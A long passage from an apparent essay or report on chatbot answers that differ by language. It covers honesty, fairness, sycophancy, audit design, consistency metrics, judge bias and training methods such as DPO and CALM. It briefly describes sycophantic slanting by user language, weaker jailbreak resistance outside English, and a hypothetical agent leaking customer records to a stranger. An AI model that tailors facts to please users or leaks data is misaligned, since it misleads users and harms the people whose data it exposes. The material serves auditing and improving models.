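Consistency would let them infer something about the Swahili replies. Suppose a model's English answer is unacceptable on a share *e* of questions, and its Swahili answer differs in substance from the English one on a share *d*. Every unacceptable Swahili answer either matches an unacceptable English answer or differs from the English one. So, provided that the same answers are acceptable in both languages,

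share of unacceptable Swahili answers ≤ e + d

If *e* is 0.3% and *d* is 1%, at most 1.3% of the Swahili answers are unacceptable. If *d* is 16%, the limit rises to 16.3%, so a nearly perfect English score guarantees little about the Swahili answers. The true figure may be far lower, since many of the differences could be harmless or even improvements, but the developer can't know that without reading the answers that differ.

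Comparing the answers still requires someone who reads Swahili, but it takes less expertise than grading every answer. A translator can see that one reply recommends surgery and the other doesn't, and can pass only the pairs that differ to a doctor. The limit also applies only to the kinds of question tested. Refusals vary by language too, so the same reasoning applies to a model's safeguards.

### Honesty, fairness and flattery

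A candidate who promises farmers she will keep a subsidy and promises city voters she will abolish it is dishonest, even if neither group hears about the other speech. She may talk more about farming to the farmers and more about buses in the city, but she may not assert something to one audience and deny it to the other. DeepSeek's Korean answer that kimchi is Korean and its Chinese answer that it isn't look a lot like the candidate's two promises.

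Unlike the candidate, who knows her real plan and hides it, a language model may have no single belief behind its two answers, in which case it isn't lying. But it can still mislead its users, who each take the reply as the assistant's considered answer. Under OpenAI's current Model Spec, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about. A model that gives opposite answers to the same question has good reason to be uncertain, and a confident answer in either language conceals that.

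The argument from fairness doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs. In the test on American elections, chatbots gave accurate and complete answers less often in Spanish than in English. A voter who reads only Spanish can't switch to the better version and has no way of knowing it exists. OpenAI says it publishes its Spec partly because people need to be able to identify and question how AI treats them. That is difficult when each person sees answers in only one language.

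Fairness doesn't justify every kind of consistency, though. A developer could close the election gap by making the English answers as incomplete as the Spanish ones, but Spanish speakers would gain nothing from that.

Drift can also resemble flattery, which AI researchers call *sycophancy* and usually treat as an alignment failure. A flattering chatbot works out what a user would like to hear and adjusts its claims to match. If it takes Russian as a sign that the user supports Russia, and describes the war accordingly, it is doing much the same thing based on a cruder clue. OpenAI's approach to the Spec rules this out. Users can change a model's tone just by the way they write, but only an explicit instruction can change its truthfulness or objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

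The comparison with flattery doesn't cover every case. GPT-4o-mini's moral answers changed with the language but didn't match what people in the relevant countries think, so the model wasn't telling users what they wanted to hear. The changes were still unjustified, and training the model not to flatter people might not remove them.

### Consistently wrong

A model that overpraises business plans in both English and Hindi is consistent but biased. If the developer fixes the English replies first, consistency falls, even though English speakers are better off and nobody is worse off. A developer who rewarded consistency alone would have a reason to undo the fix. Consistency is therefore a poor target by itself, but it is still relevant to alignment, because a model that answers well in every language will also be consistent wherever there is only one good answer.

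Some questions have several good answers. If a model recommends one novel when asked in French and an equally good one when asked in Italian, that is technically drift, but it isn't worth spending time on.

### Translating every prompt

A company could get almost perfect consistency across languages without changing its model. Its software would translate each prompt into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the reply back. A critic might say that consistency this easy to achieve can't reveal much about a model's values.

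The critic is right that the agreement would then come from the software around the model. OpenAI similarly explains that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. Still, someone writing in Hindi would benefit from the same frank assessment as someone writing in English, whatever produced it.

The drawbacks of translating every question into English are harder to see. Translation changes some questions. A Chinese question about *paocai* might become one about kimchi, and the informality of a German user's *du* would be lost. Any slant in the English answers would spread to every language, and bilingual users would no longer see conflicting answers that might have alerted them to it.

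Translation would also leave the training data unchanged. If a model had learned a flattering account of a government from state media, anyone who ran it without the translation software would still get that account. The same could happen when the model reads Chinese documents during an English task. If every answer came from English, a government that wanted to influence chatbots would have a good reason to publish more in English.

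### Whose values would be the same everywhere?

The most serious objection to uniform answers is that somebody has to choose them. If a model gives the same moral advice in every language, that advice may reflect the views of English speakers, or of a few hundred people at one company.

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 55 questions from the World Values Survey, five times each. Countries disagree strongly on these questions, which include whether homosexuality is justifiable and whether men make better political leaders. Pourdavood then compared Claude's answers with national averages from up to 90 countries. The answers correlated most closely with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States ranked 14th (0.77) and Libya last (0.28).

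On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer fell outside the range of national averages. For example, it gave homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood concludes that Claude takes positions no human population holds, and suggests that principles such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" push a model to the end of every scale.

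This finding is less dramatic than it sounds, because it compares one respondent with national averages. Anyone in the most accepting country who answers 10 is also beyond every national average. One question asked whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours, and scored the two possible answers as 1 and 2. The national averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer falls outside the range. Claude's answers are clearly at the liberal end, but many people would give the same ones. Pourdavood acknowledges that Claude may favour the ends of scales because it lacks the ambivalence that leads people to moderate their answers.

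Pourdavood also turned each question into a request for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family asks what to do after his son comes out as gay. Some versions began with "I'm writing to you from" followed by the name of one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Nigeria and Egypt. A model judge placed each reply on the original survey scale. Naming a country moved the replies by only about 0.11 standard deviations on average, and no single country had a clear effect. Of 545 comparisons, 138 showed any change, and 83 of those moved towards opinion in the named country. Claude told users that the answer depended on their own culture or values in only 3.5% of its replies.

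This experiment changed the person's country but kept every prompt in English, which is the reverse of a test for drift. Pourdavood points out that a universalist would welcome the result, because everyone gets advice based on equality and autonomy. A pluralist would object that people need help with the situation they are in.

The scores don't show whether they got that help, because a score measures only how accepting a reply is of the son, not whether it mentions that Egypt prosecutes gay men. A good reply to a father in Cairo could support his son as firmly as a reply to a father in Stockholm and also caution the father about who else should know, but both replies would get the same score. Advice should take the danger of prosecution into account. Consistency across languages allows this because the two fathers live in different places. It requires only that the father in Cairo get the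 same warning whether he asks in Arabic or English.

Naming Egypt in English hardly changed Sonnet 4's position, but when GPT-5.4 and newer Claude models scored moral topics, they generally scored homosexuality lower in Arabic. If both effects occurred in one model, its views would depend more on the language than on what the user said about where they live. The two tests used different models and questions, so these results are only a reason to run the tests together.

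Pourdavood can't show that the constitution caused Claude's liberal answers. Removing the instruction to answer as a survey respondent raised refusals from 15% to 44%, but the answers Claude still gave were almost the same. The smaller Haiku 4.5 model also gave very similar answers. This suggests that the views come from training, but pretraining text and human ratings could have produced them instead of the constitution. Pourdavood also examined principles from an older constitution, and both models predate the January 2026 version.

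The objection is still a good one, because consistency doesn't determine which values a model should have. Pourdavood suggests involving people from around the world in writing such constitutions. An earlier experiment gathered principles from about 1,000 members of the public, all from the United States. But drift between languages is no substitute for asking people, since nobody in Cairo chose the views that a model happens to express in Arabic. A consistent model at least expresses one set of views that people everywhere can examine and criticise.

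### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI has made the more specific commitment. In its February 2026 statement, it says that localization, by which it means deliberately adapting a model to a country, may affect language or tone but can't change "the substance or balance of facts presented". Requiring balance also rules out an account of Mao that omits the famine, even if every sentence in it is true.

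If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each affected reply is supposed to state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds. OpenAI's statement doesn't cover laws that also ban this notice.

These promises fit the way the Model Spec ranks its rules. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that localization should never override any principle above the lowest level, called "guideline", except to comply with the law. Tone and style are guidelines, while truthfulness and objectivity rank one level higher, so the hierarchy separates the manner of an answer from its substance.

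The commitment has two limits. First, it covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require companies that build on its models, and organisations that manage ChatGPT subscriptions for their members, to follow the same principles, so a broadcaster's or a university's chatbot might not. Second, the localization promise concerns only changes that OpenAI makes on purpose. OpenAI could keep that promise even if ChatGPT's Chinese answers favoured Beijing by accident. The rule against quiet drift in objectivity covers that case better, and OpenAI says that if training accidentally teaches a model to violate the Spec, it treats this as "a serious bug".

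In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including care as well as honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style so that style can depend more on users' preferences. That fits the idea that manner may vary freely.

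A new principle about social norms is more ambiguous. Newsroom America reports that care now includes following relevant social and professional norms. In a country where people avoid criticising the government in public, a model could take this as a reason to leave criticism out. The honesty value should prevent that, but it could conflict with the new principle. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the change of emphasis may have little effect.

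Anthropic has no comparable rule. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and by good values they mean care and practical wisdom, not a fixed set of "correct" values. They admit that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. For example, anyone can check ChatGPT's answers in two languages against OpenAI's sentence about substance and balance, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary between languages.

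Anthropic thinks that deciding whether Claude should be consistent across languages would mean weighing the views of the people who speak each one. That works well for deciding how warm Claude should be in Hindi, but less well for deciding whether Claude should mention that a café will run out of money, because the café's finances are the same in every language.

### Countries that want their own AI

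Governments increasingly talk about *sovereign AI*, meaning AI that a country controls or at least shapes for itself. According to OpenAI, governments want more than systems translated into their language, but only a few countries can build the most advanced models. Most countries therefore have to adapt someone else's model.

OpenAI's *The next phase of education for countries* describes a nationwide deployment of ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, led by Estonia's education ministry through the AI Leap Foundation. OpenAI says the deployment reached more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers in its first year. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Estonian scientists helped develop the product, which encourages students to work things out instead of copying an answer. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*,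 Visak of AI Leap argues that Estonia itself had to start steering AI, because otherwise the market and private companies would.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry about one company's values, and it doesn't conflict with consistency. If a school wants its chatbot to ask questions before giving answers, the chatbot should do so in every language. An Estonian model and a French one could also differ in their teaching methods or views without either drifting.

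Estonia has a particular interest in consistency because many of its people speak Russian at home. Suppose a pupil in Narva, a mostly Russian-speaking city on the border, asks a chatbot in Russian how Estonia became part of the Soviet Union, and her classmate asks in Estonian. Both should read that the Soviet Union occupied and annexed the country in 1940, and that Russia's government disputes this. If the chatbot repeated the Russian government's version when asked in Russian, Estonia would have steered the AI only for pupils who write in Estonian.

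A ministry could also ask for a slant of its own, such as a chatbot that leaves out the Estonians who collaborated with the Nazi occupation. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts might not prevent this, because ChatGPT Edu is a product for institutions, and OpenAI only encourages institutions to follow that principle. OpenAI forbids manipulation in every deployment, but a quiet omission might not count as manipulation. Consistency wouldn't help either if the omission were the same in Estonian and Russian. The pupils would depend largely on the ministry to be honest with them, as they would in a country that trained its own model.

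## How to audit a model for unjustified differences

Anyone who can send a chatbot a few thousand messages can check whether its answers differ between languages. A ministry, newspaper or developer can do this without seeing the training text, but must control what changes from one message to the next.

### Choosing and translating the questions

Auditors should begin by writing down how the answer to each question ought to vary. The date the Berlin Wall fell should be the same in every language and place. The deadline for challenging a dismissal should depend on where someone works, but not on the language. Whether parents may read a teenager's messages is contested, so auditors can't mark a verdict as right or wrong, but the model should either give the same verdict in every language or decline in all of them.

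Deciding in advance which answers should differ keeps auditors from inventing a cultural reason for a difference they find later. Auditors need to split some questions, such as which fish to eat during pregnancy, because only part of the answer depends on the place.

Translators then put the questions into each language, and native speakers check that the versions are equivalent. A fluent translation can still fail this check. National AI safety institutes encountered this problem in a joint test described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The prompts were in Hong Kong Cantonese, but the Canadian reviewers judged the replies by the laws that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test whether the model would violate copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so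 helping with the request would not have violated copyright there.

An audit can measure the effect of language only with questions that have exact translations. *Who Gets Named* (2026) tested which estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers chatbots recommend in several European countries. It used 120 prompts, but only nine of the English ones had an exact counterpart in a local language, and it based its test of language on those nine.

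Many bilingual people also mix languages within a sentence. In *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 2,619 factual questions into 18 Indian languages. For 11 of these, they also made versions that put English words into the Indian language's grammar, and had native speakers check both. The small models they tested were up to 50 percentage points less accurate in an Indian language than in English, but only about five points less accurate on the mixed questions. An audit that used only pure Hindi and pure English could therefore exaggerate the accuracy gap for people who mix the two.

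### Crossing language with place

The central step is to ask each question in every language, first without naming a place and then naming each place in turn. The invented figures below show how often a chatbot gives Germany's three-week deadline for challenging a dismissal.

| Replies giving three weeks (%, invented) | No place stated | "I work in Germany" | "I work in Turkey" |
|---|---|---|---|
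| Asked in German | 95 | 98 | 3 |
| Asked in Turkish | 20 | 70 | 2 |

Along each row, only the place changes. In German, the share of answers that give Germany's deadline falls from 98% to 3% when the user works in Turkey instead of Germany. This difference is localization, which the user needs. Down each column, only the language changes. Users who say they work in Germany get the right deadline 98% of the time in German but only 70% of the time in Turkish, a drift of 28 points.

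The column with no place stated shows what the model assumes about the user's location from the language alone. A large gap between languages can be reasonable there if the reply names the country it assumes, since most people who write in Turkish live in Turkey. An auditor who tested only that column couldn't tell whether the model would also ignore a place the user had stated.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used part of this design. The study gave ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts were in English or in the main language of one of ten countries, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two model judges rated the advice from 1 (family and community come first) to 5 (the individual comes first). When the prompt stated the country, switching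 from English to the local language lowered Claude's average rating by 0.14 and raised Gemini's by 0.14. GPT-5.4's rose by 0.09, which could be chance.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country. The data don't establish that, because 0.09 is not much smaller than the change in Gemini's ratings. The study also pairs each local language only with its own country. It includes no user in Germany who writes in Hindi, so we can't tell whether Hindi changes Claude's advice for everyone or only for people from India.

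Audits need prompts in the local language, because English prompts that name the country can miss a bias. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared how often models portray people in various roles as men when asked directly and when generating media content. The male share was higher in the media content. When the prompts named India, Nigeria or Kenya in English, this increase was small enough to be due to chance. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba, and about twice as large in Swahili.

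The effects of language and place may also depend on the model. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) measured how closely models' answers matched those of individual survey participants. On a questionnaire about morality, using the language of the participant's country or assigning the model that nationality improved the match more when the model's developer was from the same country. On the World Values Survey, assigning the nationality improved the match more when the developer was from the other country. An auditor therefore shouldn't test language and place separately and add up the results.

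Small differences in the instructions can distort a comparison between languages. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) tested every combination of question and answer language in English and Norwegian. Only the prompts that required a switch included an instruction such as "answer in Norwegian", so, as the paper notes, some of the differences may come from the instruction itself. Including such an instruction in every prompt, written in the language of the question, would remove that problem.

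How the prompt states the user's location also matters. Resck and colleagues used prompts such as "You are a person from Mexico", which tell the model to play a Mexican rather than help someone who lives in Mexico.

### How much answers vary within one language

Two replies to an identical prompt can differ in substance, so auditors need to repeat each prompt to find out how often this happens.

Suppose auditors ask 200 questions twice in Spanish and twice in English. Two replies in the same language disagree in substance on 6% of the questions, while a Spanish and an English reply disagree on 18%. If language made no difference, the two rates would be about the same, so language accounts for about 12 points. With 200 questions, the margin of error is roughly 6 points either way. Adding new questions reduces it more than repeating the same ones, because a few odd questions can dominate a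 short list.

This subtraction can make a serious difference look small. Suppose a model warns the engineer from Madrid about her café's cash in 90% of its Spanish replies and 60% of its English ones. A Spanish reply and an English reply would differ on whether they include the warning 42% of the time. Two Spanish replies would differ 18% of the time and two English replies 48%, for an average of 33%. Subtracting 33% from 42% leaves an excess of only 9 percentage points, although English replies omit the warning 30 percentage points more often. When a reply either includes something or doesn't, the excess always equals the square of the gap between the two languages' rates (0.3² = 0.09), so auditors should report the gap as well.

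Many researchers instead set the model's *temperature*, which controls randomness, to zero, so that it picks the most likely next piece of text at each step. Jeripity Venkata did this, as did Mazumder and colleagues. It makes a test easier to reproduce, but it can hide or exaggerate drift. A model that would otherwise say yes 90% of the time in Spanish and 60% in English says yes every time in both. One that would otherwise say yes 51% of the time in Spanish and 49% in English gives opposite answers in the two languages.

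Translating a question also rewords it, and rewording can sometimes change a model's answer even within one language. Auditors can measure this effect by writing two versions of each English question and comparing the answers. If the answers disagree 10% of the time, the language-specific part of the 18% shrinks from 12 points to about 8.

### Scoring how similar the answers are

Auditors comparing dozens of languages need a score that summarises each comparison. Researchers once took the facts a model got right in at least one of two languages and calculated the share it got right in both. That measure ignores cases where the model makes the same mistake in both languages. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduced *RankC* to measure consistency independently of accuracy.

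RankC compares how a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages. For "Steve Jobs worked for", for example, the candidates include Apple, Nintendo and the BBC. The score for a question with *N* candidates is

score = Σ wⱼ × P@j, with wⱼ = e^(N−j) ÷ Σ e^(N−k)

where *j* and *k* run from 1 to *N*. P@j is the overlap between the top *j* candidates in the two languages, as a share of *j*. The weight wⱼ shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 at each step down the list, so the top answers matter most. RankC is the average score over all the questions.

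With three candidates, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the model ranks them A, B, C in English, the scores for some possible Spanish rankings are:

| Spanish ranking | P@1 | P@2 | P@3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |

Swapping the lower two candidates costs little, because the user still gets A. Swapping the top two costs a lot.

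Even a completely reversed ranking gets a RankC above zero, because the full lists always contain the same candidates. Random rankings would average 0.47 with three candidates and about 0.16 with ten. Qi and colleagues used about ten candidates per question and found an average RankC of 0.25 for BLOOM-3b, a small, old model, which is only slightly better than chance. In the same study, making BLOOM about five times larger improved its accuracy but raised its average RankC by only two points.

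RankC requires the probability that a model gives each candidate, which commercial chatbots often don't reveal. *Singleton Fleiss's kappa*, which Resck and colleagues published together with a training method called C-3PO, needs only the answers to multiple-choice questions. Fleiss's kappa usually measures agreement between human raters. Here each language acts as a rater:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

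Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of language pairs that give the same answer, averaged over the questions. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which auditors calculate by squaring each option's share of all the answers and adding the squares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If a model chooses option A every time in every language, its answers always match, but Resck and colleagues set kappa to 0 because the match doesn't show whether the model understands the questions.

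"Singleton" means that each invalid answer counts as its own category, so it never matches another answer. Suppose we ask a model 100 two-option questions in two languages. It picks the same option in both languages on 50 questions and different options on 10. On the other 40, it gives a valid answer in only one language. If the two options are equally common, kappa is 0.67 when we drop those 40 questions. When we keep them as singletons, Pₒ is 0.50, Pₑ is about 0.32 and kappa falls to 0.26.

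Singleton kappa treats each refusal or garbled answer as its own category. This avoids the flaw in the Swiss voting study, where dropping refusals made models look more consistent. But if a model consistently declines to give a verdict on a contested question in every language, singleton kappa would count its replies as complete disagreement. Auditors should put deliberate refusals in one shared category and give each garbled answer its own.

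Auditors should also compare the answers themselves, not just whether they are right. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used ordinary Fleiss's kappa but recorded only whether the model solved each problem in each language, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement.

Resck and colleagues tested three freely downloadable models on everyday cultural questions in eight languages. Singleton kappa was 0.31 for the smallest, a Qwen 2.5 model, and 0.58 for the largest, a Gemma 2 model. Assigning a nationality raised these scores slightly, to averages of 0.32 and 0.62. The answers matched the assigned nationality only 42% of the time for Qwen and 58% for Gemma.

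### Separating consistency from accuracy

A model that becomes more accurate also becomes more consistent. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to separate out this effect. The method sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, then calculates how consistent the improved model would be if its answers in each group agreed only as often as before.

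| Invented example | Both right | One right | Both wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs before (%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Pairs that agree before (%) | 100 | 0 | 30 | 49 |
| Share of pairs after (%) | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Expected to agree after (%) | 100 | 0 | 30 | 66 |

If 72% of the pairs actually agree after the change, greater accuracy explains 17 of the 23 points of improvement, and something else must explain the other six.

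Diskind and colleagues applied this to a method that has a model work through each factual question in up to 13 languages and then takes the majority answer. The method raised consistency from 49.8%, when the model was asked directly, to 74.1%. Higher accuracy alone would have raised it to 68.1%, so accuracy doesn't explain the remaining 6.0 points. Their statistical tests suggest that this remaining gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

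They present these six points as an intrinsic gain in consistency, but the gain may be worth less than it sounds. Two right answers to a factual question almost always agree, and a right answer almost never agrees with a wrong one. Most of the extra agreement must therefore come from wrong answers that now match, which makes the model more predictable but leaves its users no better informed. In the invented example, the share of pairs of wrong answers that agree would have to rise from 30% to 60%.

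### When the judge is biased

Few auditors can read thousands of replies in a dozen languages, so auditors often use a model as a judge. But a judge's scores can also vary with language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same questions and replies in 23 languages, using human-checked translations. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by up to about half a point between languages. Hindi and Hebrew replies scored high, while Italian, French and Spanish ones scored low. GPT-4.1-mini and a larger Qwen 3 model showed the same pattern.

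Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges are more generous when they are less certain what good text looks like. Uncertainty explains only part of the effect.

This bias is hard to detect with the usual check of whether a judge prefers the better of two replies in the same language. A judge can pick the better reply every time and still add half a point to every Hindi score. One judge picked the better reply 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues accepted every reply that the judge scored above a fixed threshold, they accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

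Jeripity Venkata found differences of 0.14, much smaller than the half-point bias in judges' quality scores. The judges in that study rated individualism, so the bias may not carry over, but if it does, it could account for the whole effect. Auditors can test for this bias by having the judge score a reply and its translation. If the scores differ, the judge needs correcting or replacing.

*BabelJudge* (2026) offers another check that needs no human ratings. It damages a good reply in one of five ways and tests whether the judge still ranks the original higher. This can reveal a judge that is too weak in Swahili to detect a mistake, but not one that inflates the scores of all Swahili replies.

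Asking a judge whether two replies agree avoids the problem of scores, but the judge then has to read two languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested judges on pairs with one English answer and one in another language, running each comparison in both orders because judges often favour whichever answer comes first. Their accuracy depended strongly on the region the other language came from. Translating both replies into one language is another option, but it can lose the courtesies and hedges that an audit of tone is meant to measure.

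The grading instructions can cause mistakes too. *Location Not Found* (2026) has a judge record whether a reply is correct for the requested place and, separately, whether it mentions the American answer. A reply that gives the local rule and adds "unlike in the US" counts as mentioning it, so auditors who treated every mention as American bias would penalise a helpful comparison.

People therefore still need to check a sample in every language. In the safety institutes' test, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% of the English ones. They disagreed most often over replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted. With error rates this uneven, a gap of a few points between Japanese and English could come entirely from the judge's errors.

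### Answer formats and web search

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but people rarely use a chatbot that way. When *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* asked models directly about gender, 44% of the roles were male on average, compared with 66% in the media content that the same models generated. An audit based only on direct questions would have missed most of the tendency to favour men.

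Free-text tests have their own errors because replies can be misclassified. Resck and colleagues also let models answer their cultural questions freely, then used word lists to sort the replies into categories. Two replies with the same meaning counted as a disagreement if the lists didn't include their wording. An audit can use multiple choice to find suspicious topics with little effort, then have people read free-text replies on those topics.

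Web search can also cause unjustified differences. A chatbot may search in the language of the question and find a Spanish newspaper for one user and an American one for another. An unjustified difference affects users the same way whether the search or the model caused it, but the developer needs to know which one to fix.

To find out whether search causes a difference between the Spanish and English answers, auditors can run each question with search on and off, and save the sources. They can then give the model the same documents with both versions of the question. If the difference disappears, search caused it. If it remains, the model is using the same evidence differently.

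### What developers and safety institutes measure

Developers usually publish a *system card* describing how they tested a major new model. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5, released in 2025, included scores on a general knowledge exam that professional translators had put into 13 languages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also includes multilingual tests of capability. A reader's summary in Hacker News' *System Card* gives scores of 93.2%, 92.9% and 90.5% for two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on three multilingual exams.

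These scores measure accuracy, but high accuracy also guarantees some consistency between languages. A model that gets 93.2% of the same questions right in each of two languages must get at least 86.4% of them right in both. An average over many languages can hide one where the model does much worse. Exam answers also don't show whether a model describes a government more kindly in Chinese or leaves the cash shortage out of its advice in Hindi.

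The safety institutes' joint test looked at behaviour instead. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes it as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and elsewhere tested two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

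Human reviewers found 85% of one model's replies acceptable on average and 74% of the other's. Replies in other languages were generally slightly worse than those in English, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest. On privacy, though, the share of acceptable replies was lower in English than in each model's best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other, so English was a poor standard for judging the other languages.

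Average scores can also hide differences between languages. When the models gave an acceptable reply in only English or only Cantonese, it was about equally likely to be either language, so the overall scores could look similar.

Vij and colleagues report that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages reflected real differences in content, not inconsistent reviewing. But the main results come from a single run in each language. The institutes ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese ones twice, and judged the results consistent enough to continue. Without knowing how often repeated runs in each language agree, we can't tell how many of those differences would also appear between two English runs.

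The test also didn't vary language and place independently, and it covered harmful requests but not slanted history, moral verdicts or frank advice. Its method could extend to all of these, because the institutes already have native speakers who can check translations and read replies.

The institutes have since tested *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes tests for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. To audit an agent for drift, testers would have to compare its actions across languages. For example, they could check whether it sends a customer's records to a stranger who asks in Malay after refusing one who asks in English.

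## How to train a model to be consistent where it should be

If a model answers a question one way in English and another way in Spanish, a developer who wants a single answer has to decide which one should win. Training methods make this choice differently. "What is the capital of Australia?" is a useful example because many people wrongly think the answer is Sydney. Suppose a model gives each answer with these probabilities:

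| Probability (%, invented) | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Asked in Spanish | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Asked in Hindi | 35 | 55 | 10 |

The most likely answer is right in English and wrong in Spanish and Hindi.

### Following English

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, introduced INCLINE, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers and leaves the model itself alone. At each layer, a model represents text as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers ran 500 sentences and their English translations through the model. For each layer, they then found the matrix *W* that best converts the Spanish numbers into the English ones, by minimising

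Σ ‖W h(Spanish) − h(English)‖²

When someone asks about Australia in Spanish, INCLINE replaces *h* at the end of the question with *h* + α*Wh*, where α sets the size of the change. The model then processes the question more as it would in English, which should make Canberra more likely. The method is meant to make the model give its English answer, but this isn't guaranteed, because the matrix *W* comes from general sentences and contains nothing specific about Australia.

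In the original tests, INCLINE raised average accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points on five sets of questions with fixed options. Translating the questions into English with Google Translate worked better on three of the five.

Other methods change the model through *preference optimisation*, which is post-training on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The usual version is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which minimises this quantity for each pair:

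loss = −log σ(k × [log(π(better) ÷ ρ(better)) − log(π(worse) ÷ ρ(worse))])

Here π is an answer's probability under the model being trained, ρ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, *k* is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

In *MAPO*, She, Zou and colleagues (2024) used English answers to decide which answers in other languages were better. They had a model solve mathematics problems several times in another language, then used a translation model to score how closely each solution matched the English one. The closer solution in each pair counted as better. A simpler version translates the English answer and marks it as better than any answer that disagrees. For the question about Australia, Canberra would be marked as better than Sydney in both the Spanish and Hindi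 pairs.

This method always favors the English answer, even when it is wrong. If the model had said Sydney in English and Canberra in Spanish, the training would have spread the mistake to Spanish.

### Letting the languages vote

*CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) doesn't give English a special role, because models can sometimes answer questions in other languages that they can't answer in English. It has the model answer each question several times in each language and treats the most common answer as the preferred one. It then translates that answer into the language of each answer that disagrees with it, pairs the two, and uses DPO to train the model to favor the preferred answer.

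For Australia, the winner depends on how CALM counts the votes. If each language gets one vote, Sydney wins by two to one, and the training makes the English answer worse. If the model answers 20 times in each language, we would expect about 16 votes for Canberra in English, 8 in Spanish and 7 in Hindi. Canberra would then win 31 to 24, because the model gave its answer more consistently in English than in Spanish or Hindi.

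The winning answers in the original study were also often wrong, though slightly less often than the answers in any single language. But keeping only the pairs where the winner was right didn't clearly improve the results. The researchers limited CALM to questions whose answers shouldn't depend on culture, because a vote on the local emergency number would teach the model to give the same number in every language.

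### Matching the whole ranking

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, proposed DCO (direct consistency optimisation), which trains on the probabilities of all the candidate answers instead of choosing a winner first. It looks for a compromise between staying close to the original model and favouring answers that the original model finds likely in the other language. For an English question paired with its Spanish translation, the best compromise is

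new P(answer | English) ∝ P(answer | English) × P(answer | Spanish)^β₁

where ∝ means that we rescale the results so they add up to 100%. The Spanish probabilities follow the same rule with the languages swapped and β₂ in place of β₁.

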